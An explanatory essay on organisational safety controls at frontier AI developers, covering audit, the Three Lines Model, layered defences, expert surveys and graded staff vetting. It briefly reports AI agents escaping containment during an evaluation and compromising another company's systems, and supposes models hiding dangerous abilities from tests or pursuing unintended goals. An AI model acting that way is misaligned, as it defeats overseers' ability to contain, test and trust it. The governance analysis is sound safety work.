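# Organisational quality practices for AI safety: hiring, version control and compliance auditing at AI developers

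## Organisational controls and what they protect at an AI developer

An organisational control is a rule, step or check that a company uses to prevent, detect or correct a failure. For example, a bank may require two signatures on a large transfer, and a hospital may have nurses count the instruments before the surgeon closes a wound. AI developers can similarly check the backgrounds of people they hire, record every change to their software, require a second person to approve changes, audit whether staff follow the rules, and monitor their systems for signs of trouble.

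These measures matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say that weak access controls, inadequate oversight and flawed safety processes can make a catastrophe more likely, and that tests of the models mostly do not cover these weaknesses.

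### From data collection to release

Every frontier developer follows roughly the same steps for a new model. Staff collect data, train the model, test it, use it inside the company and release it, though these steps overlap in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite figures from 2024 that put major releases about 110 days apart. The failures described below are illustrations, and all are ordinary.

The developer first gathers a very large body of text, code and images, then runs programs that remove duplicates and unwanted material. If an engineer changes one of those programs and nobody records it, the developer cannot tell which data the finished model learned from when it later misbehaves. An outsider may also plant material in the data to teach the model a hidden behaviour. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, includes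 a check of training data for signs of tampering, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that computers adjust during training, first until the model predicts the data well and then to shape how it answers people. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model without paying for the training. An engineer running a quick experiment might copy the weights to a poorly protected server and forget to delete them. A thief could then steal that copy, however secure the company's main storage is.

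Next the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. A team under deadline pressure may skip a test. It may also run every test, then train the model further and release the new version without retesting it, so the test report describes a different version from the one customers use.

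Staff usually work with a new model before the public can. They often run it as an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Gomez and colleagues list misuse by insiders, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems as dangers of this period, and note that outside examiners mostly do not look at this period. For example, a monitoring program might detect an agent opening files unrelated to its task and send an alert to a mailbox that nobody reads because its owner has moved to another team.

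At release, the developer adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. If one employee can do so alone, a careless sentence can change the answers every user gets, and the tests the model passed earlier covered only the old instructions.

### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

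The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026), a short guide for public bodies, sorts controls by what they do about a problem. Preventive controls stop it from happening, detective controls find it afterwards, and corrective controls repair the damage and remove the cause. In the guide's purchasing example, a supervisor approves the order before anyone places it, accountants compare the order with the invoice and the delivery record, and staff then resolve any mismatches.

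The forgotten copy of the weights shows how the same scheme works at an AI developer:

- A preventive control would be a storage system that refuses to copy the weights until two named people have approved the request. Accountants call this segregation of duties: no one person controls every stage of a transaction.
- A detective control would be a program that searches the company's servers each night for files that look like weights and compares what it finds with the list of approved copies.
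- A corrective control would have the security team delete the stray copy, check who opened it, and change whatever let the engineer make it in the first place.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, uses two kinds of control instead of three. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook for US agencies, classes controls as preventive or detective and treats correction as part of detection. GAO holds that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how promptly correction follows. The alert in the abandoned mailbox detected something but did not reduce the risk.

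GAO tells managers to consider prevention first, mainly because it usually costs least for what it achieves. Where they cannot prevent a problem, they should detect it faster. At an AI developer, the right mix also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A team can restore yesterday's system prompt within minutes of noticing a bad edit, so quick detection limits the damage, though it does not help users who have already acted on a bad answer. Nobody can recall stolen weights. Detecting the theft tells the company what it has lost and may help it stop the next one, but this is much less useful than preventing the theft. The case for prevention is therefore stronger for weights than GAO's argument from cost.

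GAO also observes that automated controls tend to be more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. This favours blocking copying in the storage system over prohibiting it in a policy document.

### When a control fails: design, implementation and operation

A company can have a written rule and still suffer the failure that the rule is meant to prevent. This can happen in several ways, each of which needs a different fix. GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, a guide to how auditors assess controls, distinguishes them.

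There is a design deficiency when a control would fail to achieve its purpose even if everyone followed it perfectly, or when a necessary control is missing. For example, if a rule requires two people to approve any copy of the weights but covers only the main storage and not the backups, staff can follow it every day and a thief can still steal a backup.

A control has an implementation deficiency when its design is sound but the company never put it in place correctly. GAO's example is an agency that writes a policy but fails to tell the offices that should apply it. The equivalent at an AI developer might be an approval step that engineers built for the old computing cluster and never switched on for the new one.

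The remaining case is a failure of operation. The control exists and covers the right things, but people do not carry it out as designed, or the person carrying it out lacks the necessary competence or authority. For example, an approver may click "yes" on forty requests a day without opening them, or a junior reviewer may see a problem but have no power to stop the release.

GAO treats each of these as dependent on the one before, so a badly designed control cannot operate effectively, however diligent the staff. A company therefore has to find out which failure it has before it spends money on a fix. For example, more training will not fix a rule that omits backups, and lengthening a policy will not help if the approver never read it.

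Assessing a control's design and assessing its operation also require different evidence. An examiner can judge much of a design by reading documents. To judge operation, GAO has auditors ask whether people applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently they applied it, and who applied it or by what means. Answering these questions takes records from the whole period. If the organisation used substantially different controls at different times, its managers must assess each version separately, which is slow at a frontier developer that changes its release process with every model. An outsider who reads a company's published safety framework can at most form a view of its design.

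### The Three Lines Model

A company with many controls has to decide who runs each one and who checks that it works. The best-known scheme for this is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a short history from a risk-management software company, traces the idea to financial firms. Britain's financial regulator remarked in 2003 that many of them had adopted "three lines of defence". The IIA issued its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The IIA's *Statements of Position* dates the current text to 8 July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure has not changed.

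The first line is the people who do the work and own its risks. At an AI developer, these are the researchers, engineers and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or technology. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, law and security. They advise the people doing the work, monitor how they handle risk and challenge them when they handle it badly. The third line is internal audit, a team inside the company that is independent of the managers it examines and reports to the board on whether the controls work. The board sits above all three lines. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes outside auditors and regulators as more independent still.

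The IIA insists that the lines are roles, not departments, and that the numbering does not indicate a sequence in time. One team can hold both first-line and second-line roles. For example, Schuett's earlier *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) places lawyers who are themselves responsible for compliance in the first line and lawyers who only write opinions for others in the second. The boundary around internal audit is firm. Second-line specialists remain part of management whatever their reporting lines, so the IIA never counts them as fully independent. Internal auditors keep their independence by staying out of management decisions, and they may not vouch for work they recently ran.

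The IIA places human resources in the first line, and security, compliance and quality assurance in the second. The placements of the other practices follow from its definitions, though a company may divide the work differently.

| Practice | Who typically runs it at an AI developer | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of staff | Human resources, on the security team's advice | First line |
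| Version control (a record of every state of a file, from which staff can restore earlier ones) | Engineers and researchers | First line |
| Change approval | Colleagues and managers of the person making the change | First line |
| Agile development (short cycles with frequent testing and release) | Product and engineering teams | First line |
| Quality management system (documented duties, procedures and records) | Quality assurance staff | Second line |
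| Monitoring of people and AI systems | Security and risk teams | Second line |
| Compliance audit (a comparison of conduct with a stated rule) | Internal auditors | Third line |
| Reports from staff about wrongdoing | Internal auditors as the contact point, as Schuett proposes | Third line |
| External audit | An outside body with access to non-public information | Outside the lines |
| Oversight | The board of directors | Above the lines |

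Internal audit checks whether preventive, detective and corrective controls exist, are well designed and work. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller points out that internal audit is not itself one of these controls.

The model mainly helps a company see gaps in how it handles risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* describes how two teams can each assume that the other is dealing with a risk. An alert can end up in a mailbox without an owner in much the same way. Critics reply that extra layers can cause the same confusion, and the article quotes one version of the complaint: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A second-line team may also see only what the first line chooses to show it, and not realise this.

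The evidence does not settle the dispute. The article's 2022 search found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, only studies of internal audit by itself. The article concludes that the result probably depends on how a company implements the model, which seems right, since assigning an owner to an ineffective control does not make it effective.

The scheme has nonetheless reached AI policy. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU code calls for signatories to assign roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. These four roles correspond closely to the board and the three lines.

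### Where the practices come from, and how they differ from work on the model

These practices all began outside AI. Segregation of duties and audit come from accounting, where the person who approves a payment should not also record it. Gomez and colleagues date internal audit as a discipline to the 1930s, and GAO first issued its standards for federal agencies in 1983, according to the draft of the latest revision, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2024). Quality management comes from factories, where managers learned to fix the process that makes faulty parts as well as throw the parts away. Software engineers developed version control, code review and short release cycles because large programs break in ways that no single programmer can foresee. Vetting comes mostly from governments, which investigate people before trusting them with secrets.

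Organisational controls act on the company around the model, while technical safety work acts on the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests, measuring what it can do, and building filters that block harmful answers. Gomez and colleagues similarly separate controls on the model from controls on the systems around it (access, logging, monitoring and incident response) and from governance, which covers who may decide on a release and who may overrule that decision. They point out that controls on the model do not protect against theft of the weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

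Organisational controls also depend on technical work. If the tests for a dangerous ability are poor, an approval process that is followed and documented perfectly will still approve a dangerous model. Developers often need both kinds of work at once. Testing, for example, requires technical work to design a good test and organisational work to make sure that nobody releases a model without running it.

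Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour quickly goes out of date, because users keep finding new ways around the safeguards and the models keep changing. Assurance about organisational controls lasts longer because logging, access controls and monitoring change more slowly, and the rules on who may make each decision are the slowest to change.

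## The argument that ordinary controls reduce AI risk, and the objections

The case for using ordinary controls at AI developers rests on five premises, and a reader may accept some and reject others:

1. Much of the harm that AI could do passes through ordinary organisational failures, such as an unrecorded change or an ignored warning.
2. Ordinary controls reduce such failures in other industries.
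3. The controls still work when the product is a trained model, whose behaviour nobody specified line by line.
4. Developers will apply the controls even when they cost speed.
5. The gain is larger than the harm from false assurance and delay.

If the first premise is false, the controls hardly matter. If the fifth is false, they make things worse.

### Whether AI harm passes through ordinary failures

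Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, devote a chapter to organisational risks. Their main AI example is a mistake at OpenAI. Researchers there were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text, using a reward, a number that determines which answers the training makes more likely. While tidying the code, they accidentally flipped the reward's sign, so the training favoured the answers it should have discouraged. The model began producing hate-filled and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the run overnight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, adds that the text stayed fluent while the training worked well towards the opposite goal.

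Ordinary controls might have caught this failure. A second engineer reviewing the change might have noticed the sign error, and an automatic check could have stopped the run when the text turned obscene. Neither would have required anyone to understand the model's inner workings.

However, a company with perfect procedures could still build a model that pursues goals its developers never intended, or one that gives a terrorist substantial help. Hendrycks and colleagues treat malicious use, competitive races and "rogue" AI as separate dangers from organisational accidents, and call controlling rogue AI a more technical problem. Someone who expects most of the harm to come from rogue AI will think the first premise covers only a small part of the risk.

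The reply is that these dangers overlap. A model with unintended goals can do harm only after a company has trained it, tested it and given it access to tools, and people make each of those decisions. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the organisations building AI may drift towards failure however capable their systems become. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts on background checks and internal audit as well as tests for dangerous abilities.

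*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) goes further, rejecting talk of risk "from AI" and locating the risk in the interactions between models, staff, incentives and users. This seems too strong. If a model hid a dangerous ability from every available test, the staff could do everything right and still release it. It is easier to defend the more modest premise that organisational failures are one route to harm and also weaken the defences against other routes. Hendrycks and colleagues give individual cases but no count, so the word "much" remains a judgement.

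### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether good organisation can prevent disasters. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have catastrophic accidents however hard their operators try. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount, a yellow maintenance tag hid the lights that showed the position of a critical valve, so the operators did not notice that it was closed.

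Perrow's theory predicts that an AI developer will eventually have a serious accident, and that some of its safety measures will contribute, because every new control adds parts that can interact. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes. They suggest, among other measures, looser coupling. For example, a developer could wait a few days between finishing a model and connecting it to internal systems, so that a fault in training does not spread at once.

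Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers set out partly to answer Perrow. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how they studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid to learn how the people running them avoid accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition that includes running at high capacity, so these organisations do not stay safe merely by doing less. Their staff look for signs of failure even when everything seems fine, report their own mistakes, study near misses and practise improvising.

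According to this research, an AI developer can keep accidents rare, but only if its staff adopt these habits. Written procedures are not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the US Air Force. According to the former launch officer Bruce Blair, it kept the codes that unlocked its nuclear missiles at "00000000" until 1977, so the locks gave almost no protection.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combines the two theories. An organisation can be reliable for years while its staff slowly drift away from good practice. When an unlikely event then occurs, the organisation is too weak to cope and has the kind of accident Perrow described.

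The research on high-reliability organisations is weaker evidence for the second premise than it first appears. The researchers chose organisations that had already avoided disaster, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway, or which habits prevented disaster. A claim about cause and effect needs more direct tests of single practices, which other researchers have done through trials of auditing and studies of firms with quality certificates.

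### Layers of defence and shared causes

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that each defence has holes that open and close at random, and that harm follows when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a study of such diagrams, describes Reason's two kinds of hole. Active failures are errors or violations by frontline workers, while latent failures arise from poor management decisions or flawed designs. In the OpenAI case, flipping the sign was an active failure, and running the training overnight with nothing to stop it was a latent one.

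Reason's model predicts that an AI developer can get strong protection from several imperfect controls. Suppose a reviewer, an automatic test and a monitoring program each miss 10% of faulty changes. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases all three miss the fault for one shared reason. Each control still misses 10% overall, so anyone who measured the controls one at a time would see no difference. The calculation has three steps:

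- Let q be each control's miss rate in the other 95% of cases. Then 0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, so q is about 0.053.
- If the controls are independent in those cases, all three miss by coincidence in 0.95 × 0.053³ of all cases, or about 0.00014.
- The total is 0.05 + 0.00014, or about 5%.

About 500 of the 10,000 faulty changes now get through, fifty times as many as before. One control alone would let 1,000 through, so adding the second and third only halves the number.

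The shared reason also determines which improvements are worth making. If a fourth control fails for the same reason, about 5% of cases still get through. A fourth control that misses 10% of cases independently of the others cuts this to about 0.5%. If the developer instead keeps the three controls and reduces the shared reason from 5% of cases to 1%, while each control still misses 10% overall, about 1.1% get through.

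Review, testing and monitoring at an AI developer could all fail for the same reason. A deadline can rush the reviewer, the testers and the monitoring staff in the same week. One engineer with administrator rights may be able to switch off both the test and the monitor. If all three controls rely on the same AI model to read code, its mistakes may affect them all.

Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failure is random, and they warn that multiplying small probabilities for separate parts gives a false sense of control. The example supports their point about independence, but it is not an argument against layering, since 5% is still better than 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues rightly recommend layers with different strengths and weaknesses, but a developer has to check that its own layers differ in this way.

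### Whether the controls carry over to trained models

Many ordinary controls compare a product with a specification, such as a drawing of a factory part or a list of what a program should do. A trained model has no equivalent document, because its developers choose the data and the reward and discover much of its behaviour afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers still have accidents, even though they work from well-established theory and stress-test their components to the extreme.

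They also describe KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a very high level. Researchers found a strategy that let human amateurs beat it consistently. Before that discovery, a careful manager could have approved KataGo based on all the known results and still been wrong.

A deeper objection comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose systems approach Kroll and colleagues apply to AI. Leveson holds that accidents can happen when no component has failed, because the harm arises from how components, people and rules interact. Kroll and colleagues give the example of an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The developers had worried explicitly about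 bias but still missed this. A complete record of changes and an audit against the specification would probably not have revealed the mistake either, because it was in the specification itself.

Leveson's approach implies that an AI developer can pass every test of its model and every audit of its procedures and still cause an accident. Leveson recommends analysing the whole system, including managers and incentives, and designing the danger out where possible. For example, a developer could organise its work so that engineers never need a full copy of the weights, which would be safer than adding another approval step for copying them.

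The choice of theory also affects what a company learns from its accidents. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that an accident model's assumptions affect how an investigation is done and therefore what it finds. An investigator who looks for a broken layer in the healthcare case might not find one.

But Leveson's method comes from ordinary industry, so it does not support the view that AI needs an entirely new kind of safety work. Kroll and colleagues reject that view outright. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of failed engineering projects, reports that accident investigations find similar causes across industries whose accidents look very different.

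Controls on people, files and access carry over well to AI because they mostly do not depend on knowing what a model will do. A record of who changed the code is as useful for a language model's reward code as it is for payroll software. Release approval carries over less well because it depends on tests of the model's behaviour. AI agents complicate even the first group, since access controls written with employees in mind now have to cover software that acts on its own. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which Barkett and colleagues cite, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's systems.

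### What surveyed experts thought

Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society which practices AI developers should follow, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The survey contained 50 statements about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Twenty were optional, so some have fewer answers.

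| Practice | Agreed somewhat or strongly | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring released systems and their uses | 98.0% | 51 |
| Outside audits of models before release | 98.0% | 51 |
| Outside audits of how the company governs itself | 86.5% | 37 |
| An internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 51 |
| At least two people for critical decisions | 84.2% | 38 |
| Background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees | 81.6% | 38 |
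| Treating major updates like new models | 80.4% | 51 |
| Tracking all copies of the weights | 76.9% | 39 |

Agreement across the 50 statements averaged 85.2%, so support for internal audit was about average and support for background checks slightly below. Only three of 51 respondents disagreed with internal audit, and only two of 38 with background checks. Seven of 51 disagreed that developers should treat major updates like new models, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey.

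These figures are opinions from the spring of 2023. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, since nobody had to accept a particular cost or procedure. They did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they acknowledge that their selection leaned towards experts they already knew. They suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Opinions about what companies should do also don't measure how much risk each practice removes.

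Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to answering that second question in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They approached 303 experts, and 76 responded. One survey item combined board risk committees, chief risk officers, approval by several people, ethics boards and internal audit. Between 59% and 79% of respondents agreed that this combination would effectively reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. More agreed, 70% to 91%, that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would do so. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, and the results don't show which of the combined measures the experts valued.

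In the most recent of these surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their estimates between rounds after seeing one another's reasoning. For harm from dangerous AI abilities, their average estimate was 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as before and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, a reduction of a little under half. Saeri and colleagues described those efforts only briefly and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies, so the reduction cannot be credited to organisational controls in particular.

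### Whether developers will accept the cost in speed

Neither of the newer surveys tests the fourth premise. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. Saeri and colleagues likewise had experts rate a future in which the efforts had already happened.

Saeri and colleagues explain that a company might hold back because a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while the benefit goes to society at large. Participants in a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside their survey said that companies might give up profit for safety only if their rivals did the same, and that each could tell itself that a less responsible company would otherwise be first. They also mentioned lawsuits, because a risk that a company has identified and disclosed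 can later become evidence against it. That concern applies directly to audits and written risk assessments.

The survey gives some reason for doubt. Respondents from AI companies strongly supported board risk committees and chief risk officers, rating them 1.61 and 1.53 on a scale from −2 to 2. Yet Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence in 2023 that the leading developers had either.

Some controls, however, cause little delay or benefit the company enough to justify the effort. An automatic record of code changes takes engineers almost no time and saves them a lot of it when something breaks. Guarding the weights protects the company's own investment. Self-interest should be enough to make companies adopt these controls. It is a much less reliable motive for controls that work by causing delay, such as repeating the safety tests after an update or letting a reviewer stop a release.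 The fourth premise probably fails for these slower controls unless something outside the company changes its incentives. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave governments and regulators a high share of the responsibility alongside developers.

Less competition would reduce the pressure but not remove it. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a disaster that happened without much competitive pressure, since the space race had largely faded. Barkett and colleagues blame the launch on pressure. The schedule had slipped several times, and engineers who feared that the cold would damage the rubber seals in the rocket boosters had to prove the launch unsafe to stop it. The two accounts are compatible because managers' own deadlines can create pressure. The same could happen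 at an AI developer without rivals, since it would still have launch dates.

### False assurance and delay

The most serious challenge to the fifth premise also draws on *Challenger*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the disaster to what she called the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the breach as normal. Engineers had documented damage to the seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The managers who approved the final launch sincerely believed it was safe.

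Barkett and colleagues conclude that an organisation can comply fully with all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. They cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found this kind of drift in every sector. An AI developer can come to treat each release that passes without disaster as a reason to approve the next one, even though the next model is more capable.

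False assurance can also come from checking one's own work. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled its own engineers who raised concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement at AI developers, which write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks. Kroll and colleagues add that staff can come to perform risk management for its own sake, with little connection to reducing risk.

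False assurance could outweigh the benefit of controls. Suppose a set of controls halves the chance that a release causes serious harm. If managers feel safer and make more than twice as many equally risky releases, the expected harm goes up. Managers could greatly overestimate how well the controls work. In the example of the three controls, managers who assumed the controls failed independently would believe that 0.1% of faults got through when the true figure was 5%.

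Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters for the quality of their records, and they say the cases establish how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They do not recommend giving up controls. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of managers responsible for releases, and they want objections made and answered in writing. They also want fresh evidence of safety for each more capable model, whatever happened with the last one. Finally, they recommend pre-mortems, in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. These changes address the shared causes that make several controls fail together.

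Delay can also reduce safety. If every change waits in the same queue for approval, so does the repair of a broken monitor. A developer can avoid most of this problem by letting staff restore an earlier version or make an urgent repair immediately, with a review the next day. Postponing a release also postpones any good the model would have done, and it may let a less careful rival get ahead. How much the rival's lead matters depends on whether the rival really is less careful, and a company racing against it is badly placed to judge that.

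## Background checks and hiring

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties before giving them a job or access. An AI developer may vet an engineer before she starts work, and again before she can open the files that hold a model's weights. It is meant to reduce insider risk, the risk of harm from someone with legitimate access.

### How vetting differs from other checks on staff

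*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on human and AI insiders, sorts protective measures by whether they come before or after an organisation gives someone access. Pre-trust measures include vetting, while in-trust measures include monitoring and confidential channels for colleagues' concerns. Governance and culture support both kinds.

A competence check, such as a coding interview, may show that an applicant writes excellent software, but not that he gave his real name. Access limits restrict what anyone in a given role can reach, so they still protect the company when it has misjudged someone during vetting. Continuing review is meant to detect changes after someone has joined, such as new debts or an undeclared second employer.

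Vetting mostly addresses deliberate harm. A background check would not screen out an engineer who copies the weights to a poorly protected server and forgets to delete them, or one who accidentally flips the sign of a reward.

### What a check covers

Martin and Mercer write that a background check normally covers documents, criminal records, education and work history, and may also cover finances and associations. They explain that the purpose of checking work history is to find out whether the applicant was honest in the application.

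| Part of the check | What the company does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compares documents with official records and with the person who turns up | A false or borrowed name | A real person with bad intentions |
| Education and employment | Asks universities and former employers to confirm dates and posts | Invented jobs and unexplained gaps | Misconduct that a former employer kept quiet |
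| Criminal record | Searches court or police records where the law allows | Convictions for theft or fraud | Crimes that nobody detected, and often records held abroad |
| Finances | Looks for bankruptcies and large debts | Someone whom a briber could put under pressure | Later debts, and motives other than money |
| Foreign ties | Asks about travel, business interests and contacts with officials | A link that a foreign state could exploit | Links that the person hides or forms later |

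Foreign ties are the hardest part of a background check to judge, because most of them are innocent. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on how US export rules affect AI developers, describes a test from the US arms export regulations. When deciding who can see technical data about weapons, an employer may look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or ongoing business ties. Nationality alone does not bar someone, but a researcher who flies home several times a year to see her parents may still meet part of the test.

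### Matching the check to the access

Graded vetting means checking people more thoroughly the more harm they could do with their access. Giving everyone the most thorough check would be slow, expensive and intrusive, and most staff could do little damage with the access they have. Governments already grade their own posts in this way.

Just Security proposes roughly this scheme for frontier developers:

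- Most employees need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people.
- Staff who use unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or hacking, need a review of their substantive contacts as well.
- The few who could move the raw weights or disable a model's safeguards need the most rigorous check. The company would give them a detailed questionnaire, weigh foreign influence and financial vulnerability as the government does for security clearances, and keep vetting them after they start.

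The effort to set security levels for AI developers began with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, which defined a series of levels up to Security Level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes this highest level as security that can withstand the most capable states. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national programme to reach it, lists personnel security as one of five areas of work, alongside hardware, software, facilities and support across them.

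In May 2026, the task force published a draft of the controls developers would need, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The part called *Security Architecture* divides staff into five tiers of sensitivity, with progressively stricter vetting. Under the standard's private-sector scheme, the company would rescreen staff in the lowest tier every 18 months and those in the highest every 13 months. It would also rescreen staff when they moved to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raised a concern.

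Screening at a change of role matters because employees can keep their old access when they move between teams, a problem security specialists call privilege creep. After a few years, someone the company vetted for a minor post may have access to far more than that vetting covered. Graded vetting therefore depends on an accurate list of who can access what, including contractors and system administrators.

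The European Union's code is less demanding. The security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes background checks among its measures against insider threats. According to ASIS International, these checks apply to employees and contractors who have, or might get, the relevant access. As in the other schemes, the checks depend on access rather than job title or nationality. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

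None of these schemes shows that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. A company can call former employers but has no way to search a government's intelligence files. The SL5 standard lists as an open question whether private vetting can ever suffice at the highest level, or whether governments must share information or do some of the vetting themselves.

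### The base rate

Even an accurate background check produces mostly false alarms when very few people are dangerous. Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 would do serious harm. A check that catches 60% of those 5 and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would correctly flag 3 people and wrongly flag about 100.

- The check rightly flags 0.60 × 5 = 3 people.
- It wrongly flags 0.02 × 4,995 = 99.9, or about 100 people.
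- It misses 2 people.

About 103 people are now flagged, and only 3 of them (2.9%) are dangerous. A manager who dismissed them all would lose about 33 harmless employees for each dangerous one.

The check is still informative. It raises the estimated chance that an employee is dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 34 for those it flags, and lowers it to about 1 in 2,450 for those who pass. A flag is a good reason to ask more questions but a poor reason to dismiss someone. However, 2 of the 5 dangerous employees passed, and their managers may now trust them more.

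Graded vetting reduces false alarms. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 employees can move the weights or disable safeguards, and the company runs the check only on them. It will wrongly flag about 4 people instead of 100, so investigators can look into each case properly. If 2 of the 5 dangerous people are in this group, perhaps because they sought out such posts, the check will catch 1.2 of them on average, and nearly one flag in four will be correct.

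That improvement depends on dangerous people being concentrated in the sensitive jobs. If they are spread evenly, the group of 200 contains only 0.2 dangerous people on average, and 97% of the flags are still wrong. Investigators save time either way. The company also leaves the other 4,800 people unchecked, which is sensible only if access limits keep them away from the weights.

### How well screening predicts harm

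The example's 60% detection rate is probably too high for a check at hiring. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organisations after joining. If 4 of the 5 dangerous employees turn after they are hired, the check can detect only the fifth. It then catches 0.6 people on average and still raises about 100 false alarms.

Repeating the check would catch some of the people who change, but it would also produce more false flags. If the company repeats it every year and its mistakes are independent from one year to the next, the chance that a harmless employee is flagged at least once in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which is about 480 people. In practice, the same employees would probably attract suspicion each time, for example because they have family abroad, so the check would flag fewer people, but some of them repeatedly.

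Martin and Mercer say that many personnel security practices have limited evidence behind them, and that specialists still struggle to find reliable signs that someone is becoming a danger. They report that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) are associated with a slightly higher risk. But because the starting risk is so low, even a trait that doubled it would be of little use for screening. If the starting risk were 1 in 1,000, for example, 998 of every 1,000 employees with such a trait would be harmless.

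In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan draw on past cases to warn against assuming that background checks will solve the insider problem. Checks miss things, and criminals can coerce an employee who joined with no bad intentions. Case histories show that vetting can fail, but not how often, because a spy who was deterred from applying leaves no case to study.

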